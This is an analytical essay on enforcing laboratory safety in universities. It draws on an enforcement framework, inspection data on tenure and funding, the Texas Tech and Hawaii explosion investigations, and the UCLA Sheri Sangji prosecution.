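The framework's first principle is that no incident carries a "mandatory sentence". The people judging an incident consider the harm it did or could have done, its legal consequences, how likely it was, whether it was deliberate and how often it happens. The committee later added how much control the person had compared with the institution, which was a sensible response to professors who complained about being blamed for a broken eyewash.

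Each department would gradually develop its own "common law" of what counted as minor, moderate or serious, while the safety staff tried to keep departments consistent. This was an odd solution, because the EPA considered inconsistency between departments the university's main failing.

Discretion also weakens the threat. Ayres and Braithwaite compare automatic punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it, which shows the enemy that it cannot retreat. Eastern deliberately avoided making punishment automatic. A committee could consider a professor's circumstances, but every professor could also hope to be an exception. The university's lead attorney worried that the exceptions would "gobble up the rule".

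### No written record of minor incidents

Under the framework, staff handle a minor incident by talking to the person responsible, and they decide when the talk becomes an oral warning. Nobody makes a written record unless the incident comes up in an official inspection. People from the laboratories wanted this because they feared that a system that recorded every lapse would automatically turn several small ones into a serious case.

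A committee member named Frank objected that one person could get five oral warnings from five different people and never have to fix anything. The radiation staff's unrecorded corrections had the same weakness.

His objection is strong, because tit-for-tat works only if the regulator remembers what happened last time. Repetition is also one of the main criteria for a moderately serious incident under Eastern's definitions, so without a record the same lapse can stay minor indefinitely. The twice-yearly inspections leave records but miss whatever happens between visits. When the associate lawyer asked how many people in the room spent most of their time on "chronic" problems, about half said they did.

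Committee members did want records of their own work. They thought the lead attorney's edits to their text had lost important subtleties, and they stopped taking part for a long while. To continue, they wanted complete minutes and officially recorded votes.

### A committee of the professor's peers

Butts's "don't bother me" ladder ends at the department's safety committee, where the PI's fellow professors also grade how serious each incident is. If they grade a persistent violation as "moderately serious", the PI does not face the sanctions that could close the laboratory.

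A university-wide committee makes the final decisions on discipline. Three professors who helped design the system wanted the committee to concentrate on extreme cases and leave most others to departments. Dismissal is the university's most severe sanction, and only public prosecutors can go further.

Bob, the head of radiation protection, recalled only three cases going that far in more than 25 years. In one, a scientist had broken rules on purpose and, as Bob told the committee, "foolishly put it in an email". The case reached the president, who recommended dismissal. Without the email, the university might have found it much harder to prove intent.

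Three uses of the top sanction in 25 years could mean that the pyramid worked, since Ayres and Braithwaite expected regulators to use that sanction rarely. It could also mean that officials were afraid to use it. The number of chronic problems suggests that the threat was weak, because professors who feared the top sanction should have fixed more of them. But many of these problems were broken equipment, which professors would not have been able to repair even under threat.

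Huising and Silbey conclude that professors' accountability may be an illusion. In their account, the framework never became the self-correcting system its designers intended. Eastern surrounded its uncooperative professors with people who noticed and dealt with problems. This made laboratories safer but also shielded the professors from consequences.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how much depends on the university's willingness to use its top sanction. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a PI cares only about saving time. Following a rule costs *c* hours. The safety office has a chance *p* of detecting a violation, and the university then has a chance *q* of using its top sanction, which would cost the PI *S* hours. The PI complies if

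*c* ≤ *p* × *q* × *S*

Let *c* be 20 hours, *p* be 0.5 and *S* be 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The right-hand side is then 200 × *q*, so the PI complies only if *q* is at least 0.1, meaning that the university uses the top sanction in at least one in ten of the violations it detects. If it does so in only 2% of them, the PI can expect to lose 4 hours by breaking the rule and save 20, a net saving of 16 hours.

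More inspections would not solve this, because even if the office caught every violation, the PI's expected loss would rise only to 8 hours. With detection still at 50%, the top sanction would have to take away 2,000 hours, about a year's work, to change the PI's mind.

A milder sanction that the university actually uses would work better. Suppose retraining and a written plan take 50 hours of the PI's time, and the university requires them for 80% of the violations it detects. With a 50% chance of detection, the PI expects to lose 0.5 × 0.8 × 50 = 20 hours per violation, which is just enough to deter it even if the university never closes a laboratory. A safety office probably gains more from using the middle steps of the pyramid reliably than from having a severe sanction at the top.

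If a warning comes before every harsh step, a calculating PI might also ignore the rule until the last warning and then comply. Students would work with the hazard in the meantime, and the PI would almost never face the top sanction.

In practice the PI has to guess *q*. It can't be calculated from Bob's three cases, because nobody counted how many other cases deserved the same treatment. Rumours about what happened to a colleague may therefore affect behaviour more than the twelve-page framework does.

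The model leaves out norms, reputation and concern for students, any of which can make a PI comply even when the model predicts they won't. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives whose companies had been through scandals, and found that they cared deeply about their reputations even when profits had not suffered. Braithwaite also saw nursing homes agree to expensive improvements in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. A PI who already wants to protect students may only need to hear about the danger, and a threat could produce the same stubbornness that the auditor's accusation did in Smith.

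The model also leaves out rewards. In *Responsive regulation*, an overview on his website, Braithwaite says he and his colleagues later added a "pyramid of supports", which encourages industry leaders to improve and then pulls the others up towards their standard. Eastern's framework also allows consequences for good performance. One participant in the DCHAS discussion thought universities had little leverage over professors' behaviour unless they hired people who already cared about safety, rewarded them for it, or got other professors to demand it.

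## What inspection records show about status and funding

Inspection records can be used to check safety staff's stories about star professors who ignore them, since people may remember the stars better than the ordinary offenders. In *Rank Has Its Privileges*, Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022) analysed 5,057 violations from 236 laboratories in nine departments of a research university in the eastern United States. The university had a management system and departmental coordinators much like Eastern's, and the coordinators recorded the violations between 2006 and 2010. The researchers expected professors with tenure and large grants to have more violations. They also wanted to know whether telling a PI about violations led to fewer at later inspections.

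### What the inspectors counted

Inspectors visited twice a year and recorded any departure from the safety and environmental rules as a violation. Examples included untidy laboratories, mishandled chemical waste, faulty fume hoods and researchers without safety glasses. Laboratories averaged 6.59 violations per year, but the counts varied widely. After each inspection, the PI received the findings and instructions to correct the violations.

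Each laboratory at this university kept the same inspection team throughout the five years, and every coordinator used the same protocol and form. A rise in one laboratory's count therefore probably reflects a change in the laboratory rather than a stricter inspector. Coordinators in different departments may still have had different standards, so the researchers also adjusted for department.

### Tenure and money

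Of the 236 laboratories, 182 had a tenured PI, and these had about 2.3 more violations a year than the others. The gap grew to 2.9 when the researchers adjusted for the year, the laboratory's size and department, and the PI's age, sex, race, national origin, years at the university, publications and doctoral institution. That is a large difference, given that the average was 6.59 violations a year.

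The researchers then added the logarithm of the research money each PI managed that year to their model, and its coefficient was 0.66. The logarithm must be natural, because its average of 13.44 then corresponds to about $690,000, whereas in base 10 it would correspond to more than $27 trillion. Doubling a PI's funding is therefore associated with 0.66 × ln 2, or about 0.46, more violations a year, and ten times the funding with about 1.5 more.

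| What the model includes | Laboratories | Extra violations with tenure | Coefficient on logged funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure only | 236 | 2.28 | – |
| Tenure and the adjustments above | 170 | 2.92 | – |
| The same, plus funding | 153 | −0.82 (not significant) | 0.66 |
| The same, plus how often others cite the PI | 55 | −2.13 (not significant) | 1.22 |

The tenure effect disappears once the model includes funding. Tenured professors tend to have more money, so the tenure effect in the earlier models may have been an effect of funding. But the new estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.7 to +4.0, which includes the original estimate of 2.9. These data can't separate the effect of tenure from that of funding, so Basbug and colleagues go too far when they treat the tenure hypothesis as confirmed.

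The sample also shrinks from row to row because of missing data, and the last row includes fewer than a quarter of the laboratories. Some of the change in the estimates may come from which laboratories were missing data.

Laboratories differ in many ways that nobody recorded, so the researchers also compared each one with itself in richer and poorer years. The coefficient was 0.80, but it was only marginally significant (p below 0.10 rather than the usual 0.05). The pattern was clearer when they sorted laboratories into funding bands. The same laboratory had about 3.2 more violations in years when its funding was between the 75th and 90th percentiles than in years when it was below the median, and 5.6 more when it was in the top 5%. These figures come only from laboratories that moved between bands, and there may not have been many.

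The link between funding and violations, if it is real, may not be explained by power. A PI who wins a large grant and hires six more people into the same rooms will probably have more bottles, clutter and violations without caring any less about safety. The comparisons between laboratories adjust for the number of people, but the comparisons of the same laboratory over time adjust only for publications and the year.

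Funding is also a poor predictor of violations in any particular laboratory. The correlation between the two was 0.20, so funding alone accounts for about 4% of the variation. A safety office that inspected only its best-funded laboratories would miss most violations.

### Deny, dispute, delegate

Basbug and colleagues drew on 105 interviews with coordinators and central safety staff to find out why some laboratories did not improve. They conducted some of the interviews during the inspection years and the rest between 2017 and 2019, after finding the pattern in the records.

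The staff described PIs who were often away, courting funders and outside audiences, while their laboratories grew too crowded for them to supervise. One professor with a prestigious chair, whom a coordinator called "sort of untouchable", left everything to a laboratory manager. He put safety training at the bottom of his list and said, "It's not going to happen." Another coordinator thought students in such laboratories would have been happy to get involved, but found it difficult without the PI's support.

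Basbug and colleagues sort these responses into three kinds. Some PIs deny that the rules have anything to do with safety in their laboratory. The worst laboratory one coordinator dealt with had the same problems for several years. She went over them with the laboratory's safety representative, but when she came back a few weeks later, nothing had been done. When the department's safety committee stepped in, the PI said, "I kept getting these findings, but I didn't think they were important." He began asking questions and the laboratory improved somewhat, though it still needed prodding.

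Other PIs accept that the rules apply but dispute the findings. One told a coordinator that the problems on the report were not issues in his laboratory, then sent a long email that the coordinator found "a little bit vicious". Another coordinator, who emailed a PI a list of problems under his own name, described the reaction as "Who is this guy". The list might have caused less offence if a professor had sent it.

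PIs who can neither deny nor dispute a problem may delegate it to a student or technician and take no further part. Delegating looks the most cooperative of the three responses. It may work well if the person has the time and standing to get colleagues to change, but a student who has to correct senior researchers may have neither.

The interviews explain how a PI can receive the same report year after year without acting on it, but they give only the staff's account. The PIs might have talked about broken equipment or petty findings. Basbug and colleagues did not watch the PIs respond and could not say how common each response was, but they do say that only a small minority ignored reports.

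### The third letter

Safety staff usually began with reminders and explanations. If these failed, they threatened to involve the department head or the EPA, and in the most stubborn or incompetent laboratories they fixed the problems themselves. If staff made these repairs before filling in the inspection form, they would record fewer problems for the professors who caused the most trouble, so the real gap could be wider than the recorded one.

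One coordinator described a professor who failed two or three inspections in a row. The third letter to such a professor warns that the university will close the laboratory if the next inspection finds any problems, and a postscript adds that it would then have to notify any federal funders. Staff say this letter always works. Yet the researchers searched the records and found that the university had never closed a laboratory for safety violations, only for financial misconduct or scientific fraud.

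Professors apparently believe a threat that nobody has carried out, though a calculating PI can still wait for the third letter before complying.

A gentler method worked on a department head who kept failing to take his yearly online training. The coordinator made an appointment and sat with him for two hours to go through it. He commented on the procedures, learned some things about chemical waste and suggested better ways to handle biological waste. An office couldn't do this for hundreds of professors, but it could for the few who refuse.

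### How far to trust a violation count

Inspectors have more to find in laboratories that do dangerous work. *An Analysis of Laboratory Inspections at the University of Kentucky*, a student project by Eldridge (2012), examined 3,980 inspections over three years. Laboratories equipped for broad use of hazardous chemicals had about 0.6 more violations per inspection than those with no hazardous chemicals, compared with an average of 0.68. Basbug and colleagues adjusted for department but not for the hazards in each laboratory. If well-funded chemists do more dangerous chemistry than their colleagues, some of the apparent effect of funding comes from the hazards of their work.

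The number of problems found also depends on whether the laboratory expects a visit. *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Unannounced Safety Inspections Versus Announced Inspections* (Trucks, 2017) compared the two kinds of biosafety inspection in the same laboratories at the same university, using 21 types of problem that both covered. In 2012, 75% of laboratories had no problems at announced inspections, but only 16% had none at unannounced ones. Announced inspections never found a laboratory unlocked and empty, presumably because someone was there to meet the inspector.

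An announced inspection therefore partly measures how much people tidied up beforehand. A PI who ignores inspections may get a worse report than one who has the laboratory cleaned the day before, even if both run the same risks for the rest of the year. If powerful professors are more likely to ignore inspections, their reports would make them look more dangerous than they are, but would still show that they take the safety office less seriously.

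Many violations are also only indirectly related to injuries. The University of Oregon's *Laboratory Safety Compliance* (2025) lists the most common problems from its 2024 inspections of laboratories and art studios. Inspectors found undocumented training in 48% of inspections and eyewashes that nobody had flushed weekly in 35%. A missing training record may mean that a student doesn't know how to handle a chemical, or only that someone forgot to file a form.

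### Injuries and the professor's attention

Comparing injuries directly would be better, but the records are poor. The University of Windsor's *Researchers shine light on lack of ‘safety culture’ in academic labs* summarises a review by Dana Ménard and John Trant, which found no comprehensive data on injuries or near misses in academic laboratories because reporting is voluntary. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* cites survey results in which 25–38% of people involved in an accident or injury had not even told the PI.

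The best available evidence on injuries comes from researchers' own reports. UCLA's *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015) describes a study by Imke Schroeder and colleagues that included 991 US academic laboratory workers. Among junior researchers whose PIs did not actively support safety, 72% had witnessed or suffered three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose PIs actively checked that people were working safely.

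This fits what the coordinators said about absent professors, but it is only a correlation. Several people can witness the same injury, and someone who has been hurt may judge the PI more harshly. Schroeder also said that a laboratory supervisor who monitors safety can sometimes have the same good effect as a professor, so delegation may be harmful mainly when nobody checks the work.

*From Survey to Action* (2026), a more recent survey of 245 laboratory workers at one large university, also found that faculty were often absent. About 60% of them spent less than ten hours a week in the laboratory, and they made up 72% of the respondents who did, though only 40% of all respondents. Faculty were also more likely than graduate students to call their laboratory safe, and somewhat less likely than staff to find safety audits helpful, although 85% of them did. The survey supports the explanation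 in the interviews but does not test the effect of rank, because it did not separate professors by tenure or funding.

Better follow-up can reduce the number of problems inspectors find. After a fatal laboratory fire in 2008, UCLA began returning within 48 hours to check serious problems and within 30 days to check others. Gibson, Schröder and Wayne (2014), in *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident*, report that if a PI did not act, UCLA escalated the matter to the department chair, then the dean, then the vice chancellors. UCLA could also close the laboratory. Unannounced checks, mainly on protective clothing, found about 49 problems per 100 inspections in late 2010 and about 7 per 100 in 2012.

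The improvement was large, but a death on campus and intense scrutiny from regulators may have caused much of it. Gibson and colleagues did not establish whether accidents fell too. They also did not report results by professors' rank, so the most powerful professors may have improved less than the rest.

Professors who resist safety rules often say the rules slow research. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023) tested this in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* by comparing University of California laboratories that work with chemicals and biological materials with those that do only theory or computing. After the university tightened its safety rules, the experimental laboratories' publication rates did not change significantly relative to the others. The laboratories that had most often used dangerous compounds cut back on flammable materials and unfamiliar hazardous compounds, apparently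 without changing their overall research agenda.

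## What accident investigations found about divided responsibility

Investigators can sometimes work out who could have prevented a particular accident, which inspection counts cannot show. They ask what each person knew and had the authority to do. The US Chemical Safety Board did this after a 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University. The Board is a small independent federal agency that investigates serious chemical accidents. It can recommend changes but cannot impose fines, so it depends on persuasion much as a safety office does.

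### Ten grams of an explosive

In October 2008, Texas Tech joined a research programme on detecting explosives as a subcontractor to Northeastern University. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funded the programme. Part of the work was making and testing new compounds that might explode.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* describes a fifth-year graduate student who joined the project about a year before the accident. He had never worked with explosives and prepared by reading about similar compounds. In December 2009, he and a first-year student he was mentoring began making a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They needed several batches for all their tests and worried that the batches would differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once. They did not consult the two PIs who led the research,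 and nobody weighed the product.

The PIs thought they had set a limit of 100 milligrams. They had told some students and assumed that senior students would tell newer ones, but nobody wrote it down. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams. The new batch was about 100 times the PIs' limit and more than 30 times the largest amount the two students had made before.

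The students had found that small amounts of the compound did not explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, and they assumed the same would be true of a larger amount. On 7 January 2010, the older student put about half the batch into a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the clumps with a pestle. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back without them to stir the compound once more, and it detonated. He lost three fingers of his left hand, and the blast perforated one eye and cut and burned other parts of his body, according to the Chemical Safety Board's press release *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* (2011).

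Neither PI had told him to do anything so dangerous. But students in the laboratory decided for themselves when to wear goggles, and some relied on ordinary glasses. The PIs made similar choices about their own protection.

### The earlier 30-gram batch

Two near misses had occurred in the same research groups about three years earlier. In one, a reaction gave off nitrogen with loud bangs, and the frightened student ran away. People remembered the lesson that a student should stay nearby to inform the emergency services. Nobody seems to have asked why she had started the reaction without a plan for what might go wrong.

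In the other, more relevant near miss, a student mixed up the units and made 30 grams of a known explosive, three times as much as the 2010 batch. The PI learned of this only by asking about the quantity at a group meeting, and immediately divided the material into smaller amounts. The student who was later injured saw this happen. Nobody reported it outside the research groups, and some members of those groups first heard of it after the 2010 explosion.

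I think this is the most damaging fact in the investigation. The PI recognised the danger at once and acted on it, so the groups had enough expertise and authority. But they had no rule requiring anyone to tell a PI before making the next large batch, and their weekly meetings covered results rather than the procedures students were about to use.

### Everyone had a part of the responsibility

Texas Tech's chemical hygiene plan made PIs responsible for determining the hazards of chemicals produced in their laboratories. The university did not train them to do this or check that they had done it. The PIs knew about the plan but had not read all of it. Some saw inspection reports sent to the department chair as "building a case" against them, and said they could not "babysit" their students.

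The safety office and the chemistry department's own safety adviser inspected the department's 118 laboratories. They often found general violations and reported them to the PI and the chair, but many went uncorrected. The chair also ran a research laboratory, which the Board considered a potential conflict of interest.

The safety office had no authority to close a laboratory and saw itself as a "consultant". It belonged to the facilities office and reported to the Vice President for Administration and Finance. The chair, the dean and the provost had direct authority over professors, and the Vice President for Research controlled research policies and internal research money. The safety office was neither required nor expected to send its inspection findings to the provost or the Vice President for Research.

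DHS could have imposed safety conditions or ended the funding. Its agreement with Northeastern required committees to approve research on human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA in advance, but had no such requirement for explosives. A general clause left researchers' safety to the university. After the accident, DHS began requiring written procedures and outside review by experts, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

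Outside regulation was weak too. OSHA's laboratory standard, the model for Texas Tech's plan, mainly concerns harm from chemical exposure rather than explosions. It also did not bind Texas Tech, because federal OSHA does not cover state employees and Texas had not extended workplace safety law to them. The Chemical Safety Board noted in slides for a webinar on the case that about half of the 120 university accidents in its database had happened at public universities in states under federal OSHA.

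### What happened to the recommendations

The Board made four recommendations in 2011. It asked OSHA to publish a bulletin on physical hazards such as explosions, and the American Chemical Society to write guidance on assessing hazards in research laboratories. It asked Texas Tech to extend its hygiene plan to physical hazards, with a programme to check that people followed the plan, and to set up a system for reporting accidents and near misses.

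The Chemical Safety Board closed both of its recommendations to Texas Tech on 1 June 2015 as "Acceptable Action". According to the Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* on the hygiene plan, Texas Tech issued a revised plan in 2013, updated it in 2015 and required everyone working in laboratories to complete training on it. The Board had also asked for a programme to verify that the plan was "communicated, followed, and enforced at all levels", but the summary describes no such programme. The Board seems to have accepted a revised plan and a training course in place of enforcement, which is much harder to document.

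The reporting system came closer to what the Chemical Safety Board had requested. In 2014, Texas Tech launched an online form that lets people report near misses anonymously, and the university publishes the lessons it draws from accidents. A new Assistant Vice President for safety became responsible for making sure problems are fixed. According to the Board, a committee decides whether to take an incident to the leaders of the department, the college or the provost's office. The Board's summary does not include the number of reports or repairs, so readers cannot tell from it whether students use the system.

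OSHA later added physical hazards to the non-mandatory appendix of its laboratory standard, and the American Chemical Society published a guide to evaluating hazards in 2015, but neither step required professors to do anything.

The Board listed as a "key lesson" that safety inspectors should report to someone with the power to make improvements, but it made no formal recommendation based on its findings about authority. By then, Texas Tech had already moved its safety office under the Vice President for Research.

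### A gas tank in Hawaii

On 16 March 2016, a tank of hydrogen and oxygen exploded at the University of Hawaii at Manoa, and a postdoctoral researcher lost an arm. The university's safety office already reported to the Vice Chancellor for Research, the same arrangement that Texas Tech adopted.

The university hired a team from the University of California to investigate. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016) describes a laboratory that made bioplastics by feeding hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide to bacteria. The PI's original design kept the oxygen in a separate line, but he and the researcher later decided to mix all three gases in a 13-gallon tank, which was simpler and gave a uniform supply. The manufacturer had designed the tank for dry air only and warned against storing flammable gases in it.

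The PI showed some concern for safety when he asked the researcher about her safety responsibilities before hiring her, which the investigators considered good and uncommon practice. She had trained in Britain, where written hazard assessments are routine. In notes for an October 2015 meeting, she pointed out that several papers recommended keeping oxygen below 4.0–6.9% to avoid an explosion, and asked whether they needed to consider this. She also asked whether higher levels that worked on a small scale would be safe to scale up, and whether she needed a flame-proof lab coat.

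The investigators found no answers to these questions, and her later notes raised no more safety concerns. The PI may have answered aloud, since the two met every week. But between 1 February and 16 March she filled the tank 11 times, and the ten mixtures she analysed contained about 20% to 38% oxygen. She and the PI thought this was safe because the pressure stayed below the tank's limit.

There were other warnings. She told the PI that she got electric shocks when she touched the tank and a smaller pressure vessel. The day before the explosion, she pressed the button on the small vessel's digital gauge and heard a crack inside, and the culture dishes in the vessel were singed and broken. The PI advised her not to use that vessel again, but the large tank had the same model of gauge and held the same gases, and it exploded when she pressed the button on its gauge. Investigators later found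 the small vessel back in an incubator, pressurised and full of bacterial cultures.

A university technician repaired leaks in the tank before its first use. He assumed the tank was for air, and told the investigators he would have refused the job if he had known it was for hydrogen. He had no authority over the experiment, but his refusal might have stopped it.

### The January inspection

The safety office inspected the laboratory in January 2016, when the tank was already there, and noted only problems with documentation. In the second volume of the report, the UC Center for Laboratory Safety argues that an inspector who had talked to the researchers might have learned that they were combining the gases in a storage tank. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the researcher's notebook shows she first filled the tank on 1 February. In January the inspector could have learned of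 the plan and of the smaller vessel, which the laboratory had been filling with the same explosive mixture for months.

The inspector's checklist covered how gas cylinders were stored but not how people used them. Only two of the safety office's 22 staff directly supported research laboratories, on a campus with more than 500 laboratory rooms. Inspectors sometimes visited when no researchers were there, and they did not return to check that PIs had corrected the reported problems. The committee that was supposed to enforce the hygiene plan had apparently not met for years.

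A direct line to the Vice Chancellor for Research was of little use when the safety office had nothing alarming to tell him.

Neither funder, the Office of Naval Research or the European company Bio-on, asked for a risk analysis. The Navy office's explosives rules covered hydrogen and oxygen as liquids but not as gases.

### Missing power, unused power and missing information

The two investigations make it possible to compare what the people involved knew with what they could do:

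| Who | What they knew | What they could do | Why the work continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIs at Texas Tech | An earlier 30-gram batch, but not the new one | Set written limits and stop any experiment | They had no system for learning about large batches |
| Department chair at Texas Tech | Repeated general violations | Press PIs to correct them | The violations often went uncorrected |
| Safety office at Texas Tech | The same violations, but not the new batch | Inspect, advise and report | It could not close a laboratory and did not know about the batch |
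| DHS | That the research involved explosives | Set conditions or end the funding | It left safety to the university |
| PI in Hawaii | The gas mixture, the shocks and the near miss | Stop the experiment | He did not recognise the danger |
| Safety office in Hawaii | Problems with documentation | Question the researchers and report to the Vice Chancellor | It did not know how they used the tank |

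The safety office at Texas Tech clearly lacked the power to close the laboratory, but that power would probably not have prevented this explosion, because an inspector would still have needed to learn about a batch that even the PIs did not know about. Stronger enforcement might have helped by forcing the laboratory to adopt written procedures years earlier.

The bigger problem was that people did not use the power they had. After the accident, all the universities in the DHS programme voluntarily stopped their work on explosives, for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere, and then introduced quantity limits. An expert board recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams for the whole programme, based on Navy guidelines indicating that this amount could injure someone, but not permanently. Texas Tech's PIs chose 50 milligrams, and they could have put a limit like this in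 writing at any time before the accident.

The Hawaii case is harder to classify because the PI had the authority and most of the relevant facts, but needed someone to explain what the facts meant. The investigators thought the accident would have been unlikely if other members of his institute had reviewed the experiment, and they recommended a faculty-led committee for dangerous work. Professors are often poor at disciplining each other, as Eastern's "don't bother me" ladder suggests, but they may be much better at spotting an explosive gas mixture. A colleague can also warn a PI about one without having any power to punish.

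The researcher came closest to recognising the danger. She could presumably have refused to fill the tank again, but she had been in the laboratory for only five months and her PI was a well-known expert in the field. The investigators could not interview her during their visit to ask why she continued.

### What an accident report can prove

Accident reports are good evidence about who knew what. The Hawaii team had the researcher's dated notes and purchase records. The evidence from Texas Tech is weaker, because the laboratory notebooks were undated and the Board relied mainly on interviews with people who already knew the outcome.

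Even the physical cause of an accident can be hard to establish. The University of Hawaiʻi's *Investigation continues into lab explosion at UH* (2016) reports that the Honolulu Fire Department identified equipment as the probable cause. The California team tested an identical gauge, could not reproduce a stray current, and concluded that static electricity had probably ignited the gas. The disagreement matters little for prevention, because almost any spark could have ignited the mixture.

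Organisational causes are much harder to prove. The Board began with James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when gaps in several layers of protection line up. It then looked for gaps at every level and found some at each. Investigators who expect organisational failures will probably find some at any university, including those that have had no explosions.

An accident report cannot show how strongly a university's organisation is associated with explosions, because it does not examine universities without accidents. Suppose, as an invented example, that every university that had a serious explosion kept its safety office under the finance department. If 80% of the universities without explosions did the same, learning that a university was organised this way would multiply the odds of an explosion by only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. If only 10% did, it would multiply the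 odds by ten. The Board acknowledged that it had studied a single event and called for a larger study.

The Hawaii team called the two explosions "remarkably similar in the institutional issues involved". Its judgment was not fully independent, since the team had read the Texas Tech report and recommended it to the university's leaders. The differences between the two cases may be more informative. Hawaii's case shows that having the safety office report to the head of research does not always prevent accidents, though one case cannot show that a reporting line causes them.

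### Who will investigate the next explosion?

The Chemical Safety Board may close. It requested $0 in its *Budget Request FY 2027* because President Trump's budget would eliminate its funding. Congress gave it $14 million for 2026, and the House Appropriations Committee approved the same amount for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). For now, the Board depends on a stopgap law that keeps federal agencies open through 11 December 2026, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026).

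The Board is also short of leaders. Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, reported in June that only two of its five seats were filled. Its staff were then investigating a chemical tank rupture that had killed 11 people at a paper mill in Washington State. The White House told Sherwood that the Board was unconstitutional and duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA.

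The Board's investigation at Texas Tech did not duplicate OSHA's work, because OSHA had no jurisdiction over the university as an employer. If the Board closes, a university outside OSHA's jurisdiction will probably have to investigate its own explosions or choose and pay someone else to do it, as the University of Hawaii did.

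## The UCLA prosecution after Sheri Sangji's death

Unlike the Chemical Safety Board, a prosecutor can threaten a professor with prison. Los Angeles prosecutors did so after a fire killed Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The case was probably the first US criminal prosecution over an accident in an academic laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times. Sangji worked for Patrick Harran, a chemistry professor who had arrived in July 2008 with tenure, an endowed chair and $3.2 million to set up his laboratory. Less than two months before the fire, a safety officer had reported that people in the laboratory were not wearing lab coats.

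### From the inspection to the fire

The fullest account is *Investigation Report* (Baudendistel, 2009), by an investigator for Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency. It describes how Michael Wheatley, the chemistry department's safety officer, inspected Harran's temporary laboratories on 30 October 2008. Wheatley had about 250 laboratories to look after and had started inspecting that month. Andrew Roberts, a graduate student, showed him around. Neither Roberts nor the two other people Wheatley saw was wearing a lab coat.

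Wheatley's report of 5 November listed problems with chemical storage. It also noted that people in two of the laboratories were not wearing eye protection, gloves or lab coats, and said they must wear coats and gloves when handling hazardous materials.

The safety office usually gave PIs 30 days to correct problems, so Harran had until about 5 December. He emailed to ask for an extension until his group moved to its permanent space upstairs, and Wheatley agreed. The extension made sense for the surplus solvents, because the temporary space was less than half the size of the new one and had no stockroom, but not for the lab coats, which people could have started wearing immediately.

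The group was still in the temporary laboratories on 29 December. Sangji needed about 160 ml of tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air, and was drawing it up about 53 ml at a time with a 60 ml plastic syringe. The plunger came out, and the liquid spilled on her hands and body and set fire to her synthetic sweatshirt. A colleague tried to smother the flames with his own lab coat, then poured water over her. She had burns on about 43% of her body and died on 16 January 2009.

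### Who faced charges, and for what

In May 2009, Cal/OSHA cited UCLA for four violations: keeping no training records, failing to correct unsafe conditions in time, failing to train employees and failing to require suitable clothing. UCLA paid the $31,875 fine but appealed the findings, according to *UCLA appeals findings of lab fire report* (2009) in the Daily Bruin, the university's student newspaper. LAist reported that state regulators later added $67,720 in fines, which UCLA also planned to fight.

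That inquiry did not conclude that anyone had broken the rules intentionally, according to the Daily Bruin (2012). Baudendistel's separate criminal investigation listed involuntary manslaughter and wilful violation of a safety standard causing death as possible crimes. On 27 December 2011, prosecutors charged Harran and the Regents, the University of California's governing board, with the safety violation but not with manslaughter.

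News reports differ on whether Harran faced three counts or four. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement*, its settlement with the Regents, lists three felony counts against the university for failing to train Sangji, correct unsafe conditions and require suitable clothing. Daily Bruin's *UCLA professor and UC regents charged in staff member's death* (2011), which cites the felony complaint, lists the same three counts against each defendant. By 2014, reporters were listing four counts against Harran, so prosecutors probably added one after the original filing.

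Estimates of his possible sentence vary even more. Chemistry World's *Out-of-court agreement resolves ongoing lab safety case* gives a maximum of four and a half years. Huising and Silbey wrote that he faced 18 years, but they also give a maximum of three years for each offence, so even four counts would add up to only 12 years.

The charge comes from section 6425(a) of California's Labor Code, which requires prosecutors to prove that someone wilfully violated a safety standard and that the violation caused an employee's death or lasting injury. The section applies to employers and to employees who direct others or control a workplace. Harran had recruited Sangji and was her direct supervisor, so prosecutors could charge him as well as the university. The safety staff had known for years that researchers went without lab coats, but prosecutors did not charge them, probably because the staff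 had no line authority.

In California criminal law, acting "wilfully" generally means choosing to do something, or choosing not to, even without wanting to hurt anyone or break the law. Wheatley's report was therefore important evidence, because it could help prosecutors argue that Harran knew about the missing lab coats and let people keep working without them.

### Was Sangji trained?

Harran and UCLA argued that Sangji was an experienced chemist who had been trained in the experiment and chose not to wear protective clothing. She had a chemistry degree, three summers of college research and a few months' experience at Norac Pharma. In her first week, Harran had watched her transfer a less dangerous chemical without letting air in, and he saw no problems. She had done the tert-butyllithium reaction on 17 October, at about a third of the scale she used later. A postdoctoral researcher in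 the group thought the procedure was complicated for someone at her level, but not difficult if she followed the instructions.

But Sangji had not worked with chemicals that ignite in air, either at college or at Norac, where a senior chemist supervised her closely. Harran told Baudendistel that he had never discussed tert-butyllithium with her. He assumed that Paul Hurley, a senior postdoctoral researcher, would show her how to handle it, but never checked. Hurley, who had left UCLA in November, could not remember what, if anything, he had taught her.

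The manufacturer's instructions specified a needle one to two feet long and nitrogen pressure to fill the syringe, so that nobody had to pull the plunger. Sangji's needle was about two inches long, too short to reach the liquid unless she tipped the bottle. One of the manufacturer's chemists said he would put no more than 30 ml into a 60 ml syringe.

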